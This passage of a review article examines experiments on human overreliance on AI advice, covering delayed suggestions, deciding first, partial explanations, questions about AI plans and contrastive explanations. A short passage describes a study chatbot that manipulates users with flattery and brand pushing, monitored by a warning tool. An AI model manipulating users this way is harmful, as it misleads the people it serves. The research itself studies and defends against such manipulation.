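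The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and proposed replacing the one with the second most. A careful reader could notice that, for example, rice was missing from the AI's list, but couldn't detect the error from the figures in the explanation, which described only the replacements.

### What the first experiment found

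The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Each used two of the displays and answered 12 scored questions per display, three of which the AI got wrong. On those questions, participants chose the ingredient to remove as follows.

| Display | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient | Correct ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Any of the three delays | 48% | 26% | 27% |

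Overreliance fell by 16 percentage points (p = .003), and correct answers, rather than other mistakes, made up nearly all of the change. But people without AI found the correct ingredient on 49% of the same questions. Showing the suggestion immediately had lowered accuracy on these questions by 41 points, and the delays recovered 19 of them.

The result is weaker for the whole decision, which also included choosing a replacement. The share of participants who followed the AI's wrong suggestion on both choices fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. Fully correct decisions rose from 3% to 9%.

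Delaying the AI's suggestion did not improve overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 57% of the time with a delay. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that acceptance of its correct answers fell from about 72% to about 67%. This five-point loss offset most of the 19-point gain on the questions the AI got wrong, because those were only a quarter of the total.

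Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three delays for these results and found no significant differences between them. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to asking people to decide first, or to think the wait would have worked on its own.

### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

The average ratings show only a mild version of the trade-off the experiment is often remembered for, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. On five-point scales, participants rated the delayed displays as significantly more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted the delayed displays slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task equally difficult with both.

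The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. Participants who trusted and liked a display more did worse on the questions the AI got wrong, and those who found the task more difficult did better on them. But people who trust an AI may accept more of its errors under any design, so these correlations do not show that protecting people from the AI's errors makes them dislike a display.

### Who benefits from being made to think?

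A forcing function can't make people think hard while they pause, so Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They split the participants at the median score and analysed each half separately.

| Need for cognition | Display | Correct ingredient accepted when AI right | Wrong ingredient accepted when AI wrong |
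|---|---|---|---|
| High | At once | about 85% | 77% |
| High | Delayed | about 81% | 57% |
| Low | At once | about 57% | 50% |
| Low | Delayed | about 50% | 37% |

Overreliance fell by about a quarter in both halves, from 77% to 57% among people high in need for cognition and from 50% to 37% among those low in it, but only the fall in the high half was significant. People low in need for cognition started with less overreliance because they more often picked some other wrong ingredient. The high half seems to have gained more in discrimination, with $d'$ rising from about 0.3 to 0.7, compared with about 0.2 to 0.3 in the low half. These $d'$ values use figures for correct answers that are again worked out from the averages.

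People high in need for cognition also made significantly more fully correct decisions on the questions that the AI got wrong, up from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% in the low half could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. That is plausible, but they did not report a direct test of whether the effects differ, and a significant result in only one half is weak evidence that they do.

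People high in need for cognition seemed to gain most from forcing but also liked it least. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while trust among the others did not change. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forcing to people low in need for cognition, who might need it more and object to it less.

Related designs have had similar results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition benefited more from seeing an explanation without a recommendation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that these people also benefited more from explanations in an experiment where some explanations were partial.

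### Asking for advice, or getting it only after a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested delay with a much more accurate AI. People in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The researchers used the real output of a face-recognition model, which was right for 92.5% of the pairs. They did not tell participants this figure, and the AI answered only "match" or "mismatch", with no explanation in words.

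In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer at once for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key only 26.5% of the time. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were about 13% lower if people had to press a key than if they saw the answer at once, a difference that just reached significance (p = .049). When the AI was wrong, the odds were about 40% higher, but there were too few such pairs to rule out chance. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably.

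Withholding the answer protected people from the AI's mistakes only when they didn't ask for it. On pairs that the AI got wrong, people who asked for the answer did no better than people who were shown it immediately, and on average did slightly worse. Kokje and colleagues think participants asked when they were unsure, which would mean that those who asked were the least able to judge the answer.

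By contrast, a request for more detail seems to be a sign that someone already doubts the AI's answer. In another experiment, 77 people compared pairs of faces and always saw the AI's answer, but for half of the pairs they had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 12% of pairs when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which suggests that they had some sense of which answers were doubtful. When they asked, they followed the AI less. This made them less accurate when the AI was right, and didn't make them detectably more accurate when it was wrong.

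The last experiment is closest to the decide-first design. Its 86 participants judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with the AI's answer on screen, and 40 where they first decided alone. In the decide-first block, the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted theirs, and they could then change their minds. Participants knew this rule, so if no answer appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Of the AI answers they saw, participants who decided first accepted 16% of the wrong ones and 59% of the correct ones, while those who saw the answer at once accepted 28% and 94%. These rates seem to support the conclusion, but they aren't directly comparable, because the figures for participants who decided first cover only the pairs on which they had already disagreed with the AI. The comparison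 between the ten datasets and the car study has the same flaw.

Comparing final decisions is fairer, and it reverses the conclusion. Delaying the AI's answer increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. The shares that Kokje and colleagues report imply that people who decided first ended up agreeing with 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 28% when the answer was shown from the start. They also agreed with slightly more of the correct answers, 96% compared with 94%. Both differences were significant in the researchers' analysis of accuracy.

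The main reason is that people and the AI often made the same mistake. On 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the participant's first answer was the same wrong answer, so no disagreement appeared to prompt them to reconsider. On another 12%, the participant was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Kokje and colleagues note that the decide-first procedure does better if the cases in which no disagreement appeared are excluded. But that removes participants' own mistakes only from the decide-first results, which makes the comparison uneven.

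These first answers also show that there was little overreliance to remove, and a forcing function can only prevent errors that the AI would otherwise have caused. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 26% of the time when working alone and 28% of the time with its answer on screen. In the meal experiment, by contrast, showing the AI's wrong suggestion immediately had cut correct answers from 49% to 8%.

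### Does forcing improve discrimination, or only lower acceptance?

The two acceptance rates from each experiment give rough values for discrimination ($d'$) and acceptance bias ($c$, negative when people lean towards accepting).

| Experiment and display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, answer at once | about 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
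| Meals, delayed | about 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.19 |
| Faces, answer at once | 94% | 28% | 2.13 | −0.49 |
| Faces, decide first, advice on disagreement | 96% | 38% | 2.03 | −0.70 |

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the delays seem to have made people accept fewer of the AI's answers overall. Acceptance fell more for wrong answers than for right ones, so people's ability to tell them apart improved from very poor to poor. In the face experiment by Kokje and colleagues, that ability hardly changed, and people became more likely to end up with the AI's answer.

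A rise in $d'$ does not prove that people scrutinised the AI's reasoning, as the theory of fast and slow thinking predicts they would. Someone who knows a little about food but ignores the AI will still match its answers more often when it is right than when it is wrong, because they are sometimes right themselves, and their $d'$ will be above zero. So delay may help mainly by letting people use their own knowledge before the AI's answer displaces it. That would still be a benefit, but it would depend on what people know, and a clearer explanation would not add to it.

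The clearest recent evidence that deciding first can help people tell good AI advice from bad comes from Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. The study recruited 240 student teachers at one Chinese university and included 218 in its main analysis. For each short classroom scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class discussions but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that this pupil was disengaged. A panel of experts chose a different answer, on the grounds that silence alone was too little evidence of disengagement.

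One group judged each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, then gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation first, gave an answer, and reviewed that answer before giving a final one. Both groups answered twice, so a second attempt alone cannot explain the benefit. The recommendations were fixed texts drafted with GPT-4 and revised by hand, and half were misleading.

Yan reports the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. With misleading advice, the group that judged first had 1.91 times the odds of a fully correct answer (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if the other group had been right 40% of the time, the group that judged first would have been right about 56% of the time. Its odds of copying the misleading plan and reason in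 full were 0.40 times those of the other group (0.30 to 0.55).

When the AI's advice was correct, the odds of a fully correct answer were 0.82 times as high if people judged first (interval 0.60 to 1.13). If 60% of answers would otherwise be fully correct, that would mean a fall to about 55%, though the data are compatible with anything from 47% to 63%. The experiment therefore did not rule out a loss of accuracy from judging first, and Yan does not claim that it did.

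When the AI's recommendation is correct, a fully correct answer is the same as full agreement with the AI. Judging first therefore multiplied the odds of full agreement by 0.40 when the AI was wrong and by 0.82 when it was right. A general fall in acceptance would have reduced both odds to a similar extent, but the confidence intervals for the two ratios do not overlap. This suggests that people became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

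The student teachers had relevant training, and the scenarios contained evidence against the misleading advice, so they had a basis for judging the advice. They also received far more bad advice than users of a good AI would. Half of their recommendations were misleading, compared with a quarter of the meal suggestions and fewer than one in thirteen of the face predictions.

### How a first answer can anchor people to their own error

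People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can anchor on their own answer and adjust too little from it, just as they can anchor on the AI's answer when it comes first. De Brito Duarte and Campos point out in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that forcing functions may reduce some biases and worsen others.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can backfire when they are wrong and the AI is right. Having committed to an answer, they may look for reasons to keep it and treat the AI's explanation as something to rebut. This habit helps them resist bad advice when their first answer is correct, but here it can keep them from accepting a correction. In *Confirmation bias in AI assisted decision making*, mental-health practitioners similarly favoured AI suggestions that matched what they already believed, and those who claimed more expertise were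 more sceptical when the AI disagreed with their own judgement.

In the face experiment, participants who were wrong at first kept their answer 41% of the time after learning that the AI disagreed, even though the AI was right. This was less stubborn than the AI's overall accuracy of 92.5% makes it look, because participants had already agreed with the AI on the easy pairs, and it was right on only about 64% of the pairs where they disagreed. On those pairs, participants switched to the AI's answer 44% of the time and ended up right 68% of the time, compared with about 64% if they had always switched.

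People may have good reasons for keeping a first answer, so keeping it is not by itself evidence of anchoring. Detecting anchoring requires comparing people who committed to an answer with people who did not, on the same cases. In the face experiment, those who committed first accepted slightly more of the AI's correct answers. Student teachers who committed first may have accepted fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. The two experiments therefore do not establish how much harm anchoring on a first answer does.

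Confidence may still suffer. When participants in the face experiment switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, they were no more confident than when they made an error, though they were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign that people are sceptical of contradictory advice once they have formed their own judgement.

Deciding first doesn't protect people when they make the same mistake as the AI. If they then see the AI's answer, it seems to confirm the mistake. If the answer appears only after a disagreement, as in the face experiment, seeing no answer also seems to confirm it. In the decide-first block, about two-thirds of the wrong answers that participants ended up sharing with the AI were mistakes they had made before it could influence them. A language model and its users may well be misled by the same features of a question,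 so shared errors could be common in ordinary use too.

### Biased and manipulative advice

Forcing has also failed in a setting closer to its medical origins. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence with 373 participants. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

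Bias is harder to notice than a missing ingredient. When a system overstates the risk posed by one group of patients, each recommendation can seem reasonable, and the unfairness may be visible only across many cases. Thinking harder about a single patient would then not reveal it. This may explain the failure, but given the result for need for cognition, low motivation to think could also explain it.

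Withholding the recommendation, instead of delaying it, worked better in a different experiment on mental-health emergencies. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the same kind of advice came as a descriptive flag with no recommended action.

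That result fits the idea that people do better when the AI lets them use their own judgement, at least when that judgement is sound. It does not show what they would lose if the AI's recommendations were good. People who are unbiased without advice gain nothing from a biased recommendation, but people could gain a good deal from a face-matching system that is right 92.5% of the time.

Making people respond to a warning did not clearly help in conversations with a chatbot either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a tool that monitors a chat and warns the user about attempts at manipulation, such as flattery or pushing a brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards certain choices. They followed 71.7% of these recommendations without the tool, 53.7% with a warning at the moment of manipulation, and 63.0% when they also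 had to write a response to the warning.

The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance (p = .194), so the result does not show that the written response made things worse. But only the plain warning produced a significant improvement over having no tool. This may be because repeated interruptions compete for attention in a long conversation, whereas participants in the meal and face experiments made one decision at a time. The experiment measured compliance only with recommendations that contained manipulation, so it cannot show whether the warnings made people better at telling good advice from bad or just more suspicious of the chatbot.

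## Do hints and questions work better than full explanations?

Delaying an AI's answer gives people time to think but no new information about the case. A hint or a question gives them part of the AI's reasoning and leaves the rest for them to work out. The aim is to keep the useful content of an explanation while withholding the finished argument, which people can accept at a glance.

### One problem in three forms

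Suppose a map shows two routes from a station to a hospital, and someone wants the quicker one. The route past the mill has legs of 4 and 5 minutes, 9 in total. The route through the park has legs of 3, 3 and 2 minutes, 8 in total. An AI misreads the last leg of the park route as 4 minutes, so it concludes that the mill route is quicker. It could present its reasoning in three forms.

| Form | What the person sees | How the person can catch the mistake |
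|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | "Go past the mill. That takes 4 + 5 = 9 minutes, and the park takes 3 + 3 + 4 = 10." | Compare the figures with the map |
| Partial explanation | "Go past the mill. That takes 4 + 5 = 9 minutes." | Add up the park route |
| Question | "Going past the mill takes 9 minutes. How long does the park take?" | Add up the park route |

The full explanation contains the wrong figure. A reader who checks it against the map will find the mistake, but one who doesn't will see a complete comparison that favours the mill. The partial explanation leaves out the wrong figure. Anyone who does the missing sum will discover that the park is quicker, but readers can still accept the recommendation without doing it. The question makes no recommendation, so the person has to work something out before choosing.

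The partial explanation and the question both depend on the person being able to supply the missing information, which in this case is on the map. Without the map, the partial explanation would only be a less informative version of the full one.

### Partial explanations

De Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel tested partial explanations on two tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph, a network of points joined by lines. In the other, 210 people corrected a text. In both tasks, people had help from an AI that gave no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

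This result fits poorly with the theory of cognitive forcing that Buçinca and colleagues applied to AI advice. If people overrely because they don't stop to think, partial explanations should protect them better than full ones, but overreliance was worse with partial explanations. Partial explanations did have an advantage over no explanation, but this doesn't support the theory, because they also give people information they would otherwise lack. Only the comparison with full explanations shows the effect of withholding information.

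The effort account of Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts the order that de Jong and colleagues found. Mistakes are easiest to find with a full explanation, harder with a partial one, and hardest with none. Vasconcelos and colleagues also reinterpret the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They suggest that the delays may have reduced overreliance by making the task harder, because they expect explanations to be most worth using when a task is hard.

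Both of de Jong's tasks are also fairly easy to check. A person can add up the lengths along a suggested path, and someone who knows the language can often see whether a correction is right. In such tasks, a full explanation may make mistakes as easy to see as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews used by Bansal and colleagues may have been too easy to need an explanation, and that the explanations of their LSAT questions may have been too complicated to help.

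The result may therefore not carry over to a language model's argument about a legal or medical question, which is easy to accept but hard to check. Leaving out part of such an argument might make it less persuasive and prompt the reader to think, but it might also remove the one claim the reader could have checked. A fair test would compare full and partial explanations on a task where even the full explanation does little to help readers find the AI's mistakes.

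### Explanations turned into questions

A question can leave out the AI's conclusion as well as part of its reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared questions of this kind with ordinary explanations. Their 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. (The project page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number as 210.)

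The task was to judge whether the reason given supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives one of the statements, in which the claim was that violent video games cause aggression and the reason was that a player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. A single incident is too little evidence for a general claim, and losing, rather than the violence in the game, might have caused the stabbing. Someone who already believes the claim could easily overlook both flaws.

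In one condition, the AI provided a causal explanation, giving its verdict and the reason for it. For the video-game statement, the explanation might be that the argument is invalid because one incident cannot establish a general claim. In another, the AI turned the same information into a question, such as whether it follows from one stabbing that violent games cause aggression in general. Participants in a comparison condition received no AI feedback.

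People spotted significantly more of the logically flawed statements with the questions than with the explanations or with no feedback. The advantage over explanations is surprising because the AI that gave the explanations was always correct. A participant who accepted all its verdicts would have made no mistakes, so the people who saw explanations must have rejected some of them. Perhaps people resisted being told that an argument for something they believed was bad, and were more willing to find the flaw themselves.

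The experiment could not measure overreliance because its AI was always correct. It shows that a question can help people use good advice, but not what a question does when the AI is wrong. If an AI wrongly classified a sound argument as flawed, its question would prompt the reader to look for a flaw that doesn't exist. The reader might then believe they had found the flaw themselves, and be more confident in the mistake than if the AI had stated it.

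It matters just as much whether people also became less willing to accept valid statements. Danry and colleagues claim an improvement only for flawed statements, and general suspicion would produce that improvement too. Suppose people given explanations called 60% of the flawed statements and 80% of the valid ones valid, while people given questions called 45% and 68% valid. The second group would catch 15 percentage points more of the flawed statements, but $d'$ would be about 0.59 in both groups. The whole gain would come from being readier to call statements invalid, which would also lead people to reject more valid ones.

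There is some reason to suspect an effect of this kind. A question such as "does it really follow?" can sound like a challenge even when the argument is sound, so it can act as advice by implying its answer. MIT Media Lab also reports that the questions made people want to check more sources before deciding, which could be a sign of better thinking or of doubt about everything.

Questions have also worked well in teaching. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite a study of programming students in which the most effective technique led them through the reasoning step by step before revealing the AI's code. That technique was meant to help students learn, so it may not be a quick way to catch mistakes in a finished document.

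### Questions about an AI's plan

Before producing a long piece of work, many AI tools now show the user a plan of the steps they propose to take. A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding early, but it can also look sensible enough to approve without much thought. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help in an experiment with 214 people.

The participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States in 2025, reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written them all in advance, so everyone saw the same texts. The researchers had it put a mistake into three of the plans:

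- The plan for analysing reviews of a productivity app contained an inappropriate step.
- The plan for tidying up the minutes of a city-council meeting lacked an essential step.
- The plan for summarising a news article contained irrelevant steps.

Each draft followed its plan, mistake included. The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay had no planted mistakes.

Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was to use. What happened next depended on their group:

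- **Assumptions.** Participants chose a step of the plan and said what the AI might have assumed in proposing it. They could pick from several answers or write their own.
- **What if.** Participants named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** Participants answered the assumption prompt and then the what-if prompt.
- **Neither.** Participants clicked a button to proceed.

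They then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. They had all seen the plan and the draft before any prompt appeared, so the study tested adding questions to an answer, whereas Danry and colleagues tested replacing an explanation with questions.

Ghosh and colleagues measured reliance from participants' written feedback. They counted a participant as overreliant if they accepted a faulty plan and missed the planted mistake, and as underreliant if they rejected a sound plan. This is a stricter test than asking participants only to accept or reject an answer, because they also had to describe the mistake.

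The groups ranked as follows.

| Prompt | People | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Lowest | Lowest |
| What if | 50 | Highest | Second highest |
| Both | 59 | In between | Second lowest |
| Neither | 60 | In between | Highest |

Comparing four groups in pairs takes six tests. If the groups did not differ, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. Ghosh and colleagues therefore adjusted their p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

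After the adjustment, the only significant difference in overreliance was between the assumption prompts and the what-if prompts (p = .008). The test statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless nearly everyone or hardly anyone missed the mistakes. No difference in underreliance remained significant.

The paper concludes that the assumption prompts "most effectively reduced overreliance", but none of the prompts differed significantly from having no prompt. The assumption prompts may have reduced overreliance, the what-if prompts may have increased it, or each may have had a small effect. A designer deciding whether to add a prompt needs the comparison with no prompt, and that comparison is inconclusive. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points, because the assumption group made only 135 judgments about faulty plans and the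 group without prompts made 180.

The evidence on underreliance is even more limited. It comes from two tasks, one of which was a warm-up with a short library notice written by the AI. The group given assumption prompts also rejected the fewest sound plans, so the prompts don't appear to have worked by making people suspicious of everything. They may have helped people tell sound plans from flawed ones, but the result could also be due to chance.

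### A contradiction in the statistics

The tests so far treat each judgment as independent, although each participant made several. Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between tasks. It covers all five tasks and counts missed mistakes and unnecessary objections together.

In the raw results, the group given assumption prompts was the most accurate and the group given what-if prompts the least. The adjusted accuracy that they report from this model is instead lowest with assumption prompts (33%) and highest with what-if prompts (58%). It is 42% with both kinds of prompt and 52% with neither.

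The most likely explanation is that the model predicts mistakes rather than correct judgments. The accuracy rates would then be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order as the raw results. The model's "accuracy" is also higher on faulty plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw results, and lower for people who think more open-mindedly. Both findings make more sense if reversed. The same reversal would mean that people high in need for cognition did slightly worse, though that could be chance. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

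If the model does predict mistakes, the assumption prompts cut the odds of a mistake to 0.45 times the odds without a prompt (p = .002). That would be direct evidence of benefit, which the raw comparisons lack. But this p-value is not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the paper's appendix gives p = .33 for the same comparison after a correction. Relying on the advantage over no prompt would be unwise until someone resolves the contradiction or repeats the experiment.

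### Why might one question work better than another?

Ghosh and colleagues think the assumption prompts suited the task better because a plan's assumptions are already present in its steps and take little effort to find. With a what-if prompt, people have to imagine a change and trace its consequences through the rest of the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant chose a step and realised the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source. Another found the what-if prompt interrupted their train of thought. In the main experiment, overall mental workload did not differ detectably between the four groups.

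The two prompts also differed in how much information they gave people. GPT-4o had written the possible assumptions and one decoy for each step, so the assumption group had specific ideas to test the plan against. The what-if prompts came from a template and contained no such ideas. The assumption prompts may therefore have done better because they gave people more to check, which would fit the finding by de Jong and his co-authors that full explanations worked better than partial ones.

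The wording of the what-if prompt may also have hurt. It asked people to start from the most critical step in the plan, which draws attention away from irrelevant steps and cannot point directly to a missing one. Irrelevant and missing steps were two of the three planted mistakes. A what-if prompt that asked what the plan had left out might have worked better.

Participants were poor judges of which prompts protected them. They rated the combination of both prompts as significantly more helpful than either one alone, although it did not detectably reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. The assumption prompts led more people to change their rating of the AI's work than no prompt did (p = .03), but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks. A changed rating is also weak evidence of benefit, because the measure counted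 any change, whether or not the new rating was closer to the truth.

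## Does it help to explain why one answer is better than another?

A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with a named alternative, whereas questions leave people to find the answer's weak point themselves. In the main experiment on contrastive explanations, people became better at the task but no better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

### Why P rather than Q?

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the answer the AI gave (the fact) and Q is the answer the person expected or had in mind (the foil). The idea comes from research on how people explain things to each other, which Miller (2017) reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most philosophers and psychologists in the field think that every why-question has a foil, even when the speaker doesn't mention it.

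Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A full account of why it labeled one picture a spider would cover the legs, eyes, wings and sting. Someone who asks why the picture shows a spider instead of a beetle only needs to hear that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that such questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer only has to know the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

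Contrastive explanations can be much shorter than full ones. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation of why it took the card has six parts, one of which is that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. If the effort account of overreliance is right, a shorter explanation should help because there is less to check.

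A reason for preferring an answer to one alternative may not be a reason for preferring it to another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". Thirst explains why Elmo drank at all, but not why he chose water over tea.

### Contrastive is not two-sided

A contrastive explanation still supports the AI's answer, whereas a two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes Natalie, a fictional 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities. An AI recommends pilates.

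A contrastive explanation might read: "Pilates suits Natalie better than resistance training. Resistance training would build more muscle, but pilates would do far more for her flexibility." A two-sided explanation might read: "For pilates: it would make Natalie more flexible, and she can do it indoors in a group. Against pilates: it builds less muscle than resistance training, and she wants more muscle." Both include a point in favor of resistance training, but only the contrastive explanation includes a verdict, so readers of the two-sided one have to weigh the points themselves.

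Some papers use "contrastive" both for explanations of why one answer is better than another and for two-sided explanations, which give the evidence for and against a claim. Buçinca and colleagues use it in the second sense when they cite a fact-checking experiment in which people overrelied less after seeing both sides. The experiment tested two-sided explanations, so it isn't evidence that explaining why one answer is better than another reduces overreliance.

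### Predicting the answer a person would give

A system can explain why its answer is better than the one a person has in mind only if it can identify that person's answer. Asking people to answer first would reveal it, but people tend to dislike getting advice after they have decided. Buçinca and colleagues therefore tried to predict the person's answer.

Their task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. They gave each exercise $y$ a score for each person $x$:

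$$f_w(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y).$$

Each $g_k$ measures how well the exercise fits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that respect counts. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an expert in human movement's rankings and another from the choices of 20 laypeople, who each chose an exercise for each of five fictional people. Each choice implied that the chosen exercise was better than the six others, which gave 600 comparisons. The lay model correctly predicted about 69% of comparisons not used to fit it, while guessing would get 50%.

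The rival was the exercise that scored highest under the lay weights, other than the AI's suggestion and the correct answer. The system compared the rival with the AI's suggestion in each respect, using the expert's weights, to find reasons for choosing one over the other. For Natalie, pilates scored higher on flexibility and resistance training scored higher on muscle. GPT-4 then wrote the explanation, with instructions to acknowledge the rival's strengths first and then argue only for the AI's choice. The screen presented the rival as what "many people" would choose.

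### Better at the task, no better at catching errors

The researchers recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the results of 628. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, depending on their group, and then five more alone. The simulated AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct answers alone, afterwards | Wrong suggestions accepted |
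|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Own answer first, then contrast with it | 43% | 59% |

The scores in the first column are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with the predicted answer did significantly better afterwards than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = .02). The gain was modest, about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. They also did better than people who had seen a contrast with a random answer, but that difference was not significant (p = .09), so it isn't clear how much the prediction contributed.

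All the groups with AI help scored higher afterwards than the group without it, but that comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only if they'd had AI help. The comparison between types of explanation doesn't have this problem.

Contrastive explanations did not detectably change accuracy during the 14 questions. Accuracy was 58% with one-sided explanations, 56% with the predicted contrast, and about 31% without AI. Overreliance was also the same, and the confidence interval makes a large fall unlikely.

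If both groups did equally well on the questions the AI got wrong, these figures imply that people accepted roughly 76% of the AI's correct suggestions with one-sided explanations and 73% with the predicted contrast. Discrimination, $d'$, would then be about 0.5 and 0.4, a difference too small to mean much.

The experiment separates choosing a good exercise for Natalie, which takes knowledge about exercise, from judging the AI, which means noticing when its suggestion doesn't fit what one knows and being willing to overrule it. Getting better at choosing exercises should help people judge the AI, but there was no detectable benefit here. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, people's initial answers improved over the 14 questions, but their final answers still matched 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions.

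That is surprising, because deciding first was one of the delays that together reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, which may cancel the benefit of deciding alone first. The tasks also differed, so their suggestion is only a plausible guess.

People who saw contrastive explanations also reported having about as much choice as people without AI, and significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations. But they accepted just as many wrong suggestions as the one-sided group, so a designer who relied on these ratings would wrongly think the display had made people more independent.

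The gain in skill might still reduce overreliance later, but the experiment could not show this because the final questions came without AI suggestions. The explanations also consistently gave true facts about exercise, even when they supported a wrong choice. If an AI gave false reasons, people might learn those just as well, a risk the researchers raise.

### Two answers without a comparison

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and an AI can do better together than either does alone. In their "Top-2" condition, people saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. This display looks similar to a contrastive explanation, but it included no argument that one answer was better than the other and no reasons against either.

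The researchers used this display only for the questions on which the model was least confident. These questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive AI assistant. The main analysis used 122 of them, and the model's own answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76.

| Accuracy of people's answers | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
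| Given parts of the problem | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers helped participants when the model was right (p = .006). The gain was smaller when the model was wrong, and could be due to chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion in 77.0% of cases when the model was correct and in 61.0% when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of overreliance.

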